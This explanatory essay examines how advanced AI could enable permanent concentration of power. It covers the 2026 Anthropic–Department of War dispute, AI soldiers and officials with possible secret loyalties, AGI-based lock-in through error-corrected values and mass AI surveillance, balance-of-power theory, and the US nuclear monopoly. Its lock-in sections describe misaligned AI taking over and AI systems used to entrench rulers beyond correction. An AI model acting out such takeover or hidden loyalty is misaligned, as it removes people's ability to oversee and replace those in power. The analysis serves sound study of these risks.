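A group that no longer benefits from democracy might also want to dismantle it. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that workers and owners of capital have always depended on each other, and that AGI and humanoid robots could end that dependence. A country's productivity and military strength would no longer depend on the size of its population. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

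Suppose an economy produces 100 when everybody works and 20 when the workers strike. Owners who give the workers 60 keep 40, which is more than the 20 they would have during a strike. If machines can produce 100 without any workers, a strike doesn't reduce output, and owners who gave up 60 would only make themselves poorer. Carvalho notes that the advanced economies built their welfare states to stave off socialist revolution. Robot soldiers could remove that threat too.

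Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, and accepts that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Generosity would also cost the owners a smaller share of output in a much richer economy. If machines raised output to 1,000, the owners could pay everyone else the same 60 and still keep 940. They might do so out of decency, or because rival owners wanted voters on their side. But repression could also become cheaper, so the owners might still choose not to share.

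Countries with a lot of oil provide a partial comparison. Their governments can live on oil revenue and have less need of taxpayers, which often makes them less accountable. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions. An elite that wants to get rid of such institutions still has to defeat the people who defend them, so Carvalho's argument is more convincing about what elites would want than about whether they could get it. (Workers could also lose their influence without anyone setting out to take it, as a later section discusses.)

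### Anthropic and the Department of War

A 2026 dispute showed how hard it can be to agree on who should control military AI. The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, had been using Anthropic's Claude models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department asked in autumn 2025 for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

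Amodei (2026) gave Anthropic's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with the technology. He thought current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, though he didn't object to them in principle. He also thought that, without proper oversight, these weapons couldn't be trusted to show the judgment of trained troops. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

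The Department held that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him that the Department would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology that missions depend on.

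The two sides may have disagreed less about the uses than about who should control them. The German broadcaster DW quoted a Pentagon spokesman who said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested the dispute could depend on what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance".

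On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed the Department of War to label the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Anthropic sued, and in August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority held that this law doesn't require malicious intent, while the dissenting judge thought it did. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's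 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

Both sides reasonably worried about unaccountable power. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and a company that could switch off an army's AI during a war would have great power over the state. But an army that can use AI for anything lawful has fewer people who might object, and the law may permit uses that lawmakers didn't foresee.

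In practice, Anthropic had less control than either argument suggests. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model after deployment, or see what the Department asked the model. The restrictions existed only in the contract. One company's refusal is also a weak check if its competitors will take the contract. The Department could use another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

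### What might restore the check

Armies and governments usually adopt new technology slowly. During the transition, most soldiers and officials will still be human, and people will have time to introduce the safeguards described later. Forethought replies that rivalry between countries could speed up adoption, and that a coup doesn't require a fully automated army. If a few battalions of soldiers can seize power, a few battalions of robots might be able to as well. The robots would still have to deter human units from intervening, so slow adoption helps most if those units stay strong enough to defeat them and can communicate without AI that the plotters control.

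Unreliable AI might also deter plotters. At a hearing in May, two appeals judges worried about unreliability from the government's side. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one calling the model "unpredictable" and the other calling it "a fundamental black box". A plotter who expects prison or death if a coup fails should be at least as worried about a system that may not do what he wants. But this protection would fade just as it became important, because armies are likely to give AI more control as it becomes more reliable.

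A more lasting protection would be AI that reliably refuses to take part in a coup. If each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1% chance of refusing an illegal order, at least one will almost certainly refuse, though the others may carry on without him. A thousand copies of the same AI system would probably all refuse or all obey. Training could therefore determine whether AI is a stronger check than human soldiers or no check at all.

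However, armies have good reasons to dislike systems that refuse orders. According to Steptoe, the Department feared that people could die if an AI model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the appeals court found this concern reasonable. An army might accept a system that refused only illegal orders, but the system would have to recognise them, perhaps within seconds. Legal questions can be difficult even for judges with months to decide. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court saw "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and its designation, whereas the California court had found retaliation.

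Courts can restrain a government even on national security. The California court's injunction against the wider measures remained in force after the appeals court's ruling in September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, although the Department could still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. But a court order works only if officials carry it out. Several agencies began dropping Claude on the day of Trump's order, long before any court had reached a final judgment on whether it was legal. Human officials can change course when a court rules against their leader, but AI systems in their place would do so only if someone had trained them to put the court first.

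Rival agencies can provide another check. Dictators have long kept a presidential guard alongside the regular army so that each can stop a coup by the other, and democracies also divide armed force among several bodies. With AI, this check works only if the agencies' systems are independent. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of having a secret loyalty. If three agencies all use the same system, there's a 10% chance that all three are compromised. If they use three unrelated systems, that chance is 0.1%.

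But with three systems, there's also a 27% chance that at least one is compromised, so the sound agencies must be strong enough to stop a disloyal one. They may not be strong enough if one developer's AI is far better than the rest, because all three agencies would then want to use it, and it might be that nobody outside that developer could check it properly.

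## What would make dominance permanent

A group that ruled through loyal AI systems might no longer have to fear its own soldiers and officials. But rulers have lost power in other ways too, and permanent dominance would require preventing all of them.

### How dominance has ended

Every ruler so far has died or will die. A ruler can choose an heir, but the heir may want different things, and rivals may fight the heir for power. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Yet ageing may do little to shorten most dictatorships. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

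Something else would remove him, often a revolt by people close to him. Joseph Saleh studied the 69 rulers of the united Roman Empire with the methods engineers use to study machine failures, and found that 62% died violently.

A regime can also survive while its values change. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. A ruler who stays in power through a change like this may still lose the kind of society he wanted to preserve.

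Outside rivals ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Rivals can also change a country without conquering it. Caplan thinks freer countries did this to the Soviet Union by demoralising party members. Japan had almost completely stopped using guns by 1853, when the arrival of an American fleet led its government to take them up again.

Natural disasters such as droughts and epidemics have usually combined with these other causes. Smallpox, for example, killed a large part of the Aztec population during the Spanish invasion.

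### Permanence as a yearly risk

If a ruler's dominance has the same chance *p* of ending every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk of ending | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.00007% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

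Small yearly risks from different causes can be roughly added together. Suppose a dictator faces a yearly risk of 3% from old age, 4% from a coup, 1% from a popular revolt and 2% from an invasion. The total is 10%, so he lasts about ten years on average. If he stops ageing, he lasts about 14 years, a gain similar to the one Sandberg found. If he also makes coups and revolts impossible, he lasts about 50. He can't expect to last close to a million years while any risk of this size remains.

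Natural disasters alone might prevent permanent dominance. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk that disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions will destroy humanity, or cause a collapse it never recovers from, at around one in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. At that rate, a regime as vulnerable as humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years.

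In practice the risk changes with time. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) reports that a distribution with several turning points accurately fits the records of emperors' violent deaths, whereas deaths that followed no pattern would have given a constant yearly risk. Saleh found that the risk was high in an emperor's first year and rose again after about 12 years. In a 2023 study of hundreds of premodern states, Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off.

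*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits one curve of growth, peak and decline to the territory of fourteen empires, and attributes the decline to growing administrative, financial and logistical burdens. But all fourteen had already fallen, so they are better evidence of how empires decline than of whether decline is inevitable.

Nobody knows what yearly risk of losing power a regime built on advanced AI would face. Suppose there's an 80% chance that the risk would be 1% a year and a 20% chance that it would be practically zero. The regime would then have about a 20% chance of lasting 1,000 years, because it would almost certainly survive if the lower figure were right. Using the average risk of 0.8% a year would instead give a 0.03% chance. The probability of permanent dominance therefore depends almost entirely on whether anyone can get the risk close to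 zero.

### How AGI could remove the old causes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make permanent dominance possible. They first explain how it could preserve a ruler's or a society's values exactly. Writing preserves only a little of what people think, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about technologies they never imagined. An AGI could discuss difficult cases at length with the people whose values it was meant to preserve, and its owners could then store the whole system. They might even store a brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain.

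Digital copies can last because a computer can compare them and repair the damaged ones. Suppose each copy of a bit (a 0 or 1) has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping each year. A single copy would have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 years without a flip. Now suppose the owners keep 21 copies and each year reset all of them to whatever the majority shows. An error survives only if at least 11 copies flip in the same year. Even for a mind of ten trillion bits, the chance of losing even one bit in a million years is about four in a billion. Better error-correcting codes need far less storage. The method assumes that errors strike independently, so the owners would have to keep the copies far enough apart that one meteorite or earthquake couldn't hit them all.

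Even a perfectly stored goal has no effect unless something acts on it, so the next step is to build AGI systems that pursue it. This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think developers could eventually make AI more reliable than human servants, because people always have some desires of their own, whereas developers can test an AI system in thousands of simulated crises and may learn to read its thoughts directly.

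The systems must also apply old values to new situations. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines a world power that wants to keep a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and reloads the original AGI whenever newer systems might have strayed. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

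An institution made of such systems could have them check one another. Some would need to learn a lot to do their work, so supervisors that had learned less would have to approve their decisions. The institution could reset any system that didn't need a long memory. For an important decision, it could start many copies of the original, describe the problem differently to each, and see whether they agreed.

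Finally, the institution would have to protect itself. Once its own systems had replaced human soldiers and officials, opponents would have to attack it, and it could watch them. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, having an AI watch each of eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. If the price fell a hundredfold, watching each person would cost about $900 a year. Computing has become between six and 300 times cheaper per decade. Finnveden and colleagues also think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power, or escaping into space.

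AI systems could survive most natural disasters more easily than humans could. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are dangerous mainly because dust blocks sunlight and crops fail. AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled, and biological diseases couldn't infect them.

| What has ended dominance | What might remove it | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
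| Death and succession | AI systems that never age, or much longer human lives | Copies that cooperate with one another |
| Drift of values | Stored originals that check newer systems | Goals that survive learning |
| Coups and revolts | AI soldiers and officials, and surveillance | Reliable alignment and far greater force |
| Outside rivals | A world government or one dominant power | An earlier victory or agreement |
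| Natural disaster | Copies in many places, with power that doesn't need sunlight | Enough wealth to prepare |

### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible, but do not estimate how likely anyone is to build one. They are confident about storage and protection, but less so about alignment and drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society that gave up growth and new technology would have few reasons to change. Leaving aside aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years.

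All of this assumes that alignment has been solved. A dominant ruler would need to solve only a fairly easy version of the problem, because human-level AI would be enough for him and he could use slow, expensive methods to check it. He might also accept an AI that shared most of his values if the alternative was a long line of human heirs. But if developers deployed AGI widely before solving alignment, misaligned AI might take over first, and its rule might also be permanent.

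The argument also assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It might get this if most of the world's powers agreed to create it. One group might also gain such dominance without their agreement, in the ways earlier sections described, though diffusion or resistance could stop it. AGI and Lock-in explains how a victor could keep its position but adds little to the case that anyone will win.

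Someone must also want to make an institution permanent. Most people might refuse to set up one they couldn't alter if they changed their minds. But some rulers have wanted lasting influence, and people with gentler aims might too, for instance to ensure that nobody ever uses a weapon capable of destroying civilisation. AGI might add another motive by speeding up wars and political change. If ten years of upheaval happened in one year, a ruler who used to face a 5% risk of losing power each year would face a 40% risk. He might have to make his society much more stable just to stay in office for life.

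A society that rejects lock-in today can still choose it later. If it has a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, the chance that it does so within 1,000 years is 63%. This is a reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually, though the yearly chance could fall towards zero if people created strong, lasting safeguards against it.

### Entrenchment in stages

A ruler wouldn't need all of this technology on his first day. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can secure their power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

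Suppose the leaders have a 5% chance of failing in each of these periods. They would then have a 42% chance of lasting seventeen periods, which is more than a million years. If the chance of failure also halved each time, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have a 90% chance of never failing. By contrast, leaders who faced a 5% risk every ten years, however long they had ruled, would have almost no chance of lasting even 2,000 years. Permanent dominance therefore depends on whether leaders become more secure the longer they rule. Scheffer and colleagues found that premodern states became more fragile in their first two centuries, so the leaders would need AI to reverse that pattern.

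MacAskill prefers the term "path dependence" to "lock-in", because an early event can have a lasting effect on the future without fixing it completely. If America or China became dominant, its government might change many times, but the world might still turn out differently than if the other had won. He expects about a third of the variance in the future's value to disappear this century, meaning that events will rule out many of the very good or very bad futures that are possible now. He expects most of that reduction to come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his own judgment and doesn't come from a model.

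Several of the events he lists could happen without a dictator. People who live for centuries could hold on to their wealth and opinions. Parents and AI developers could choose the values of the next generation, and a zealot could alter his own mind so that he never doubted his religion again. A dictator with the same technology could design citizens who sincerely supported him, so he would not need to spy on them.

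*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on MacAskill's book, singles out his claim that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" as contentious. The pattern is hard to test because we hear much less about institutions that hardened and then broke than about those that hardened and lasted. MacAskill's later essay relies less on this pattern, because it names specific technologies that would remove the old causes of change.

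### Whether total control can compete

Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he admits that his essays on why this century might be the most important in history treat it thinly. He thinks technology could remove most of the old causes of change, but he is less sure that it could remove competition between societies, since a government with complete control at home could still lose a war.

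Competition would end if the first country with very advanced AI quickly gained a lead equivalent to several centuries. It might also end if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were much easier to defend than to attack. Otherwise, Karnofsky thinks competition might continue and favour whoever was most productive and aggressive. The distant future could then be fairly predictable even though nobody had chosen it.

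The economist Robin Hanson develops this point in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, a reply to some of Karnofsky's earlier essays. He argues that a totalitarian government pays for spies and restricts useful news and conversation, so it tends to lose to societies that don't. Karnofsky had imagined digital people in a virtual world that reset itself whenever anyone threatened the regime. Hanson objects that digital people would do most of the economy's work, and if the regime replaced them with copies from generations ago, the copies wouldn't know how to use the new machines.

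Even a small loss of growth can be decisive. Suppose control reduces a country's growth from 3% a year to 2.7%. A rival that starts at the same size will be twice as large after about 240 years, and four times as large after 480. But if growth eventually stops everywhere because there is little left to invent, the gap stops widening. A regime that was always 10% poorer than its neighbours could survive if it was difficult to attack.

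A commenter on Hanson's post suggests that a regime could reset people's minds but keep the results of their research, which would make control easier. Hanson accepts that totalitarian rule is a worry under a world government, or in a place so easy to defend that it hardly has to compete. He and Karnofsky therefore disagree mostly about how likely those conditions are.

### Rot, drift and quarrels

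A regime without rivals might still decay. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson observes that firms, cities and nations can live almost indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. *Will World Government Rot?* gives software as an example of decay. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, its parts become more entangled, until it's easier to write a new one. Legal codes get more complicated in a similar way. Hanson asks whether a world government would decay like this too, and doesn't claim to know.

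Error correction can't prevent this kind of decay, because even a perfect copy of an old program becomes outdated when the world around it changes. The institution would have to either keep adapting, which is how software rots, or stop the world from changing. Only a ruler with no competitors could choose stagnation. Hanson worries in a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, about a world government that doesn't rot at all and competently pursues bad values.

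Learning could also change an AI system's goals. Finnveden and colleagues note that human values seem to be mixed up with our habits and ways of thinking. If AGI is similar, new experience could occasionally shift its goals even without hardware errors. A majority vote among copies would correct random shifts. If each of 11 copies had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that most of them did would be less than one in a billion. But if a new argument persuaded all 11 in the same way, the vote would not detect the change. The institution could halt philosophy altogether, or ban its systems from hearing such arguments, though it would first have to recognise which arguments were dangerous.

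The ruling group could also fall out. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. AGI and Lock-in suggests that they might not get along, because people partly want things for themselves and each Stalin might want to be in charge. Newly designed AI systems could avoid this problem by caring only about a shared goal, but a group of human founders would have to agree on that goal first. Until the systems were running, each founder would have a reason to seize control of them before the others did.

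Finnveden and colleagues are unsure about cybersecurity too. A hack that would do limited damage in a divided world might do worldwide damage if everyone depended on one institution. Aliens could also end that institution's dominance, although the best models the researchers know of suggest that humanity won't meet any for billions of years.

### Locking in a plural order

The same technology might preserve a world with many centres of power. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty between them. Each would need to inspect the other's systems well enough to be sure they obeyed it. Neither could then break the treaty, and both might sign it to avoid a war.

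Without some protection of this kind, dispersed power is at a disadvantage over long periods, because a single permanent victory ends it. Suppose ten countries each have a 0.01% chance per year of overpowering the rest for good. The chance that one of them will have done so within 1,000 years is about 63%.

If defence became much easier than attack, and stayed that way, countries might keep their independence without a treaty. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space, where whoever first settled a star system might hold it forever. But power can stay divided in this sense without being contestable. If ten dictators each held a tenth of the stars, none would rule the others, but their subjects might have no way to remove any of them, and newcomers would have no unclaimed stars to settle.

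A better design might keep the rules fixed and leave the results open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage from MacAskill's book that takes a similar view. If lock-in is unavoidable, he wants the values to be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory", though he would rather remove the risk of lock-in altogether.

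Countries already attempt this on a small scale in their constitutions. Germany's forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the country's federal structure, but voters can still change the government and most of the law. The ban lasts only as long as Germans respect it. An AI enforcer wouldn't depend on public respect for the rules, but it would need enough force to defeat anyone who tried to break them.

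Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a central power strong enough to stop any country from dominating the others could itself become their permanent ruler. He thinks values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. An enforcer with authority over only one narrow task would be less dangerous, but anyone who corrupted it would face no other force able to resist.

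## Whether rivals keep one another in check

If rivals could restrain one another, nobody would need a central enforcer. Scholars of international relations call this idea the balance of power. When one state threatens to dominate the rest, the others ally against it or build up their own strength until it can't dominate them.

### The theory and the record

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known version of the argument that rivals keep one another in check in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argues that because states have no government above them, a state that wants to survive has to watch how strong its neighbours are. If one grows too strong, the others can form an alliance (external balancing) or arm, reform or copy the leader's methods (internal balancing). A balance results from each state looking after itself, even if none of them wants one.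 Waltz thought this held in every century and made lasting domination by one state nearly impossible.

European history seems to support him. Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler all faced large coalitions and failed. But theorists derived the theory from that history, so testing it requires other evidence. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines earlier and non-European state systems. Its companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), contains eight case studies, including Assyria's rise in the Middle East, the Greek cities and Persia, Rome, ancient India and the warring kingdoms of ancient China.

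Waltz's theory predicts that power will usually be divided among two or more strong states, and that threatened states will ally, arm and copy their rivals. The researchers checked the outcome and the behaviour separately, because states could behave as predicted and still fail to keep power divided if their coalitions were too weak. They counted a state as balancing only if it was trying to stop the potential dominant power, so joining the strongest power against a local enemy counted as the opposite.

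In case after case, one state came to dominate. The book's wider survey covers more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. According to Oxford University Press's *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common, and most systems moved towards dominance by one power over time, though Europe was the exception.

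A balance of power that fails about half the time is far from the near-certainty Waltz claimed. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviews four books on the subject and concludes that there is strong evidence against balance as the normal condition. He also separates the claim that states try to balance from the claim that they succeed. States might often try to stop a dominant power and often fail.

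### Why coalitions fail

Stopping a dominant power helps every other state, including those that do nothing. Suppose a sixth state is certain to dominate five others unless they act, and each of the five would lose 30 if it did. Each can spend 10 on its army, which lowers the chance of domination by 20 percentage points. If all five do so, each avoids a loss of 30 by spending 10. But each state's own spending reduces its expected loss by only 6, so a state that considers only that effect leaves the spending to the others.

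Kaufman and colleagues describe several things that make it harder for rivals to keep one another in check. States may disagree about which rival is the real threat, and may prefer a strong power far away to a slightly weaker one next door. Officials and nobles who would lose from a reform may block it even if their country needs it to survive. The rising power can also offer some states a share of its gains. Qin, the kingdom that unified China in 221 BC, reformed its army and administration more thoroughly than its rivals did, made separate deals to break up alliances against it, and bribed officials at rival courts.

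Unity kept returning in China, but Oxford University Press's account of the research goes too far in saying that the country never again broke up into competing states. China was divided for most of the period between 220 and 589. The same account notes that lasting dominance required more than strength. Chinese rulers mostly left Korea, Vietnam and Japan unconquered and maintained their standing through tribute, gifts and ceremony. States that expect to survive under a dominant power have less reason to fight it.

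Whether rivals unite against a leader may also depend on the form of its power. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson found that European states often allied against the strongest land power but seldom against the leading sea power, which threatened their territory less. A country that led in AI might look more like a sea power at first, because it would sell useful services without occupying anyone's territory, and other countries might then react too late.

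Newcomers have also helped preserve balances of power. Kaufman and colleagues point out that Russia and the United States entered the European contest from its edges and helped stop states at its centre from dominating. A state that dominated the world would face no such newcomers, because every country is already part of the same system.

### Fragmented Europe and its wars

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe's failure to rebuild the Roman Empire helped to make it rich. At its height Rome ruled roughly four fifths of Europe's people, and no one since has come close for long. Rulers who competed for money and soldiers had reasons to tolerate merchants and inventors, and anyone turned away by one ruler could try another. Columbus asked the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage and was refused, but he later succeeded in Spain. If one emperor had ruled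 both countries, a single refusal could have ended the project.

This competition brought Europeans frequent wars. The sociologist Charles Tilly found that at least one great power was at war in 95% of the years of the sixteenth century and 94% of the years of the seventeenth. The Thirty Years' War alone killed perhaps five million people. The two world wars, both of which began partly as attempts to stop Germany from dominating Europe, killed at least 70 million. The European powers also conquered much of the rest of the world while they were checking one another at home.

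Balancing may not explain much of why Europe stayed divided. Scheidel emphasizes geography, including Europe's mountains and its distance from the steppe, whose horsemen repeatedly threatened and conquered parts of China. He also stresses that medieval rulers had lost Rome's ability to tax. If he is right, coalitions could stop would-be emperors more easily in Europe than they could have elsewhere.

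Nuclear weapons make it much more dangerous to restore a balance of power through war, as states did in the past. If it took one great war per century to stop somebody from dominating, and each war had a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, civilisation would have only a 35% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A balance that relied on deterrence might do much better, but deterrence would have to work every time.

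### When a majority can eliminate the rest

Coalitions can also fail because their members have to fear one another after they win. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In the simplest version of their model, everyone has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can eliminate everyone else. The survivors can then do the same among themselves, and no one can make a binding promise not to. Each person wants above all to survive, and then to have as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

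Suppose three people have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them can eliminate the third. But if 3 and 4 eliminate 5, then 4 will eliminate 3. If 5 joins either of the others, 5 will eliminate that partner next. So the weaker member of every possible pair refuses to join, and all three survive, even though no one trusts anyone or cares about fairness.

| Powers | Survivors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
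| 3, 4, 5 | All of them | The weaker member of any winning pair would be next |
| 3, 4, 8 | 8 | It has more than half of the total by itself |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | Together they outweigh 10, and they are safe from one another afterwards |

The last row is an ideal case for balance-of-power theory. The strongest member loses because the others can combine against it without fearing what happens next.

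This kind of safety is fragile, however. If 4 dies in the group of 3, 4 and 5, then 5 can eliminate 3. Growth can also upset the balance. Suppose everyone knows that 5 will become 8 next year. This is the last chance for 3 and 4 to eliminate it, while their combined 7 still exceeds its 5. But 3 can't gain by helping, because 4 would then eliminate 3. So they may let a permanent winner emerge even though they are strong enough to stop it.

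Stricter rules don't always protect the weak either. Suppose it takes more than 60% of the total power to eliminate anyone. If only 4 and 5 remain, 5 has just 56% of the power and can't eliminate 4. The two can therefore safely use their combined 75% of the power in the group of three to eliminate 3, who was safe under simple majority rule.

### The precedent objection

One objection to the idea that a bloc of countries could outgrow the rest of the world uses the same reasoning. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them formed a trading bloc, they could outgrow the other 49 and leave them economically irrelevant. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody form a bloc at all.

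The model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin can show how far this fear would protect the 49. Suppose the 100 people have nearly, but not exactly, equal power. A group of two is unstable, because the slightly stronger member can eliminate the other. A group of three is stable, for the same reason as 3, 4 and 5. Groups of four, five and six are unstable, because their three strongest members can eliminate the rest and be safe afterwards. A group of seven is stable, because it would take at least four members to eliminate the others, and the remaining group of four, five or six would be unstable.

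The stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on, each twice the previous one plus one. A bloc of 51 would not last, because 31 of its members would turn on the other 20, and those 20 would refuse to join if they saw this coming. But a bloc of 63 would be safe, and it could expel the other 37. Fear of setting a precedent prevents the smallest possible majority from taking over, but it doesn't prevent a larger one from leaving more than a third of the people with nothing.

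(If everyone had exactly equal power, a pair would be stable, because neither member would have a majority. The stable sizes would then be powers of two, and 64 people would survive.)

Forethought gives several reasons why a bloc might ignore the precedent. The bloc's members might just take the risk, as people who stage coups do. Forethought finds two other reasons most convincing. A shared ideology, such as democracy, might hold the bloc together, or the winner might be a single country whose government could stop any part of it from breaking away. In the model, a country with more than half of the total power needs no partners, like the 8 in the group of 3, 4 and 8.

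Forethought also suggests that AI might let members of a bloc make binding promises never to split, which would help the members but could hurt everyone else. With such promises, 51 of 100 people could safely expel the other 49, whereas without them the smallest safe bloc has 63 members and expels only 37. A single binding agreement among all 100 could protect everyone, but 51 of them might do better by leaving the others out.

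The model assumes that everyone knows how strong everyone else is, and that a majority always wins and suffers no losses. Real countries can lose wars they expected to win. A bloc would also need years to outgrow the rest of the world, and in that time the excluded countries could attack it or offer its members better terms. Countries are far from equal, so the number 63 can't be used to predict how many would survive. The model is more useful for showing that a majority's members can be a danger to one another, and that this protects outsiders only when the numbers happen to be right.

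### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. If rivalry were all that restrains a leader, America might have used those four years to prevent anyone else from getting the bomb. Some people wanted it to, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

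One reason America didn't do this is that its lead was much less useful than it looks in hindsight. America had around nine bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but did not expect the attack by itself to make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

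The monopoly also gave America less bargaining power than one might expect. In 1946 America proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin although he had no bomb. America supplied the city by air for almost a year instead of using nuclear weapons.

American leaders had moral and political reasons for restraint too. President Harry Truman disliked the thought of killing more civilians, and the public wanted its soldiers home. America cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to around 1.5 million in 1947. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in 1953, so waiting seemed safer than it was. The monopoly then ended as the technology spread, partly because Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb.

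Writing in the Indian newspaper Mint in 2026, the economist Kaushik Basu points out that the United States, the only country to use atomic bombs in war, did so when no other country had them. He says nuclear restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and others acquired them. He thinks the same logic may apply to AI, so the United States needn't develop it at full speed even if China won't agree to slow down.

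Basu is right about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the rest of America's nuclear monopoly is evidence against him. America used no nuclear weapons in the four years after Nagasaki, when no other country had any. It also used none in the Korean War, when it had far more of them than the Soviet Union. Rivals' bombs probably made a deliberate attack less attractive later, but they also created new dangers, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

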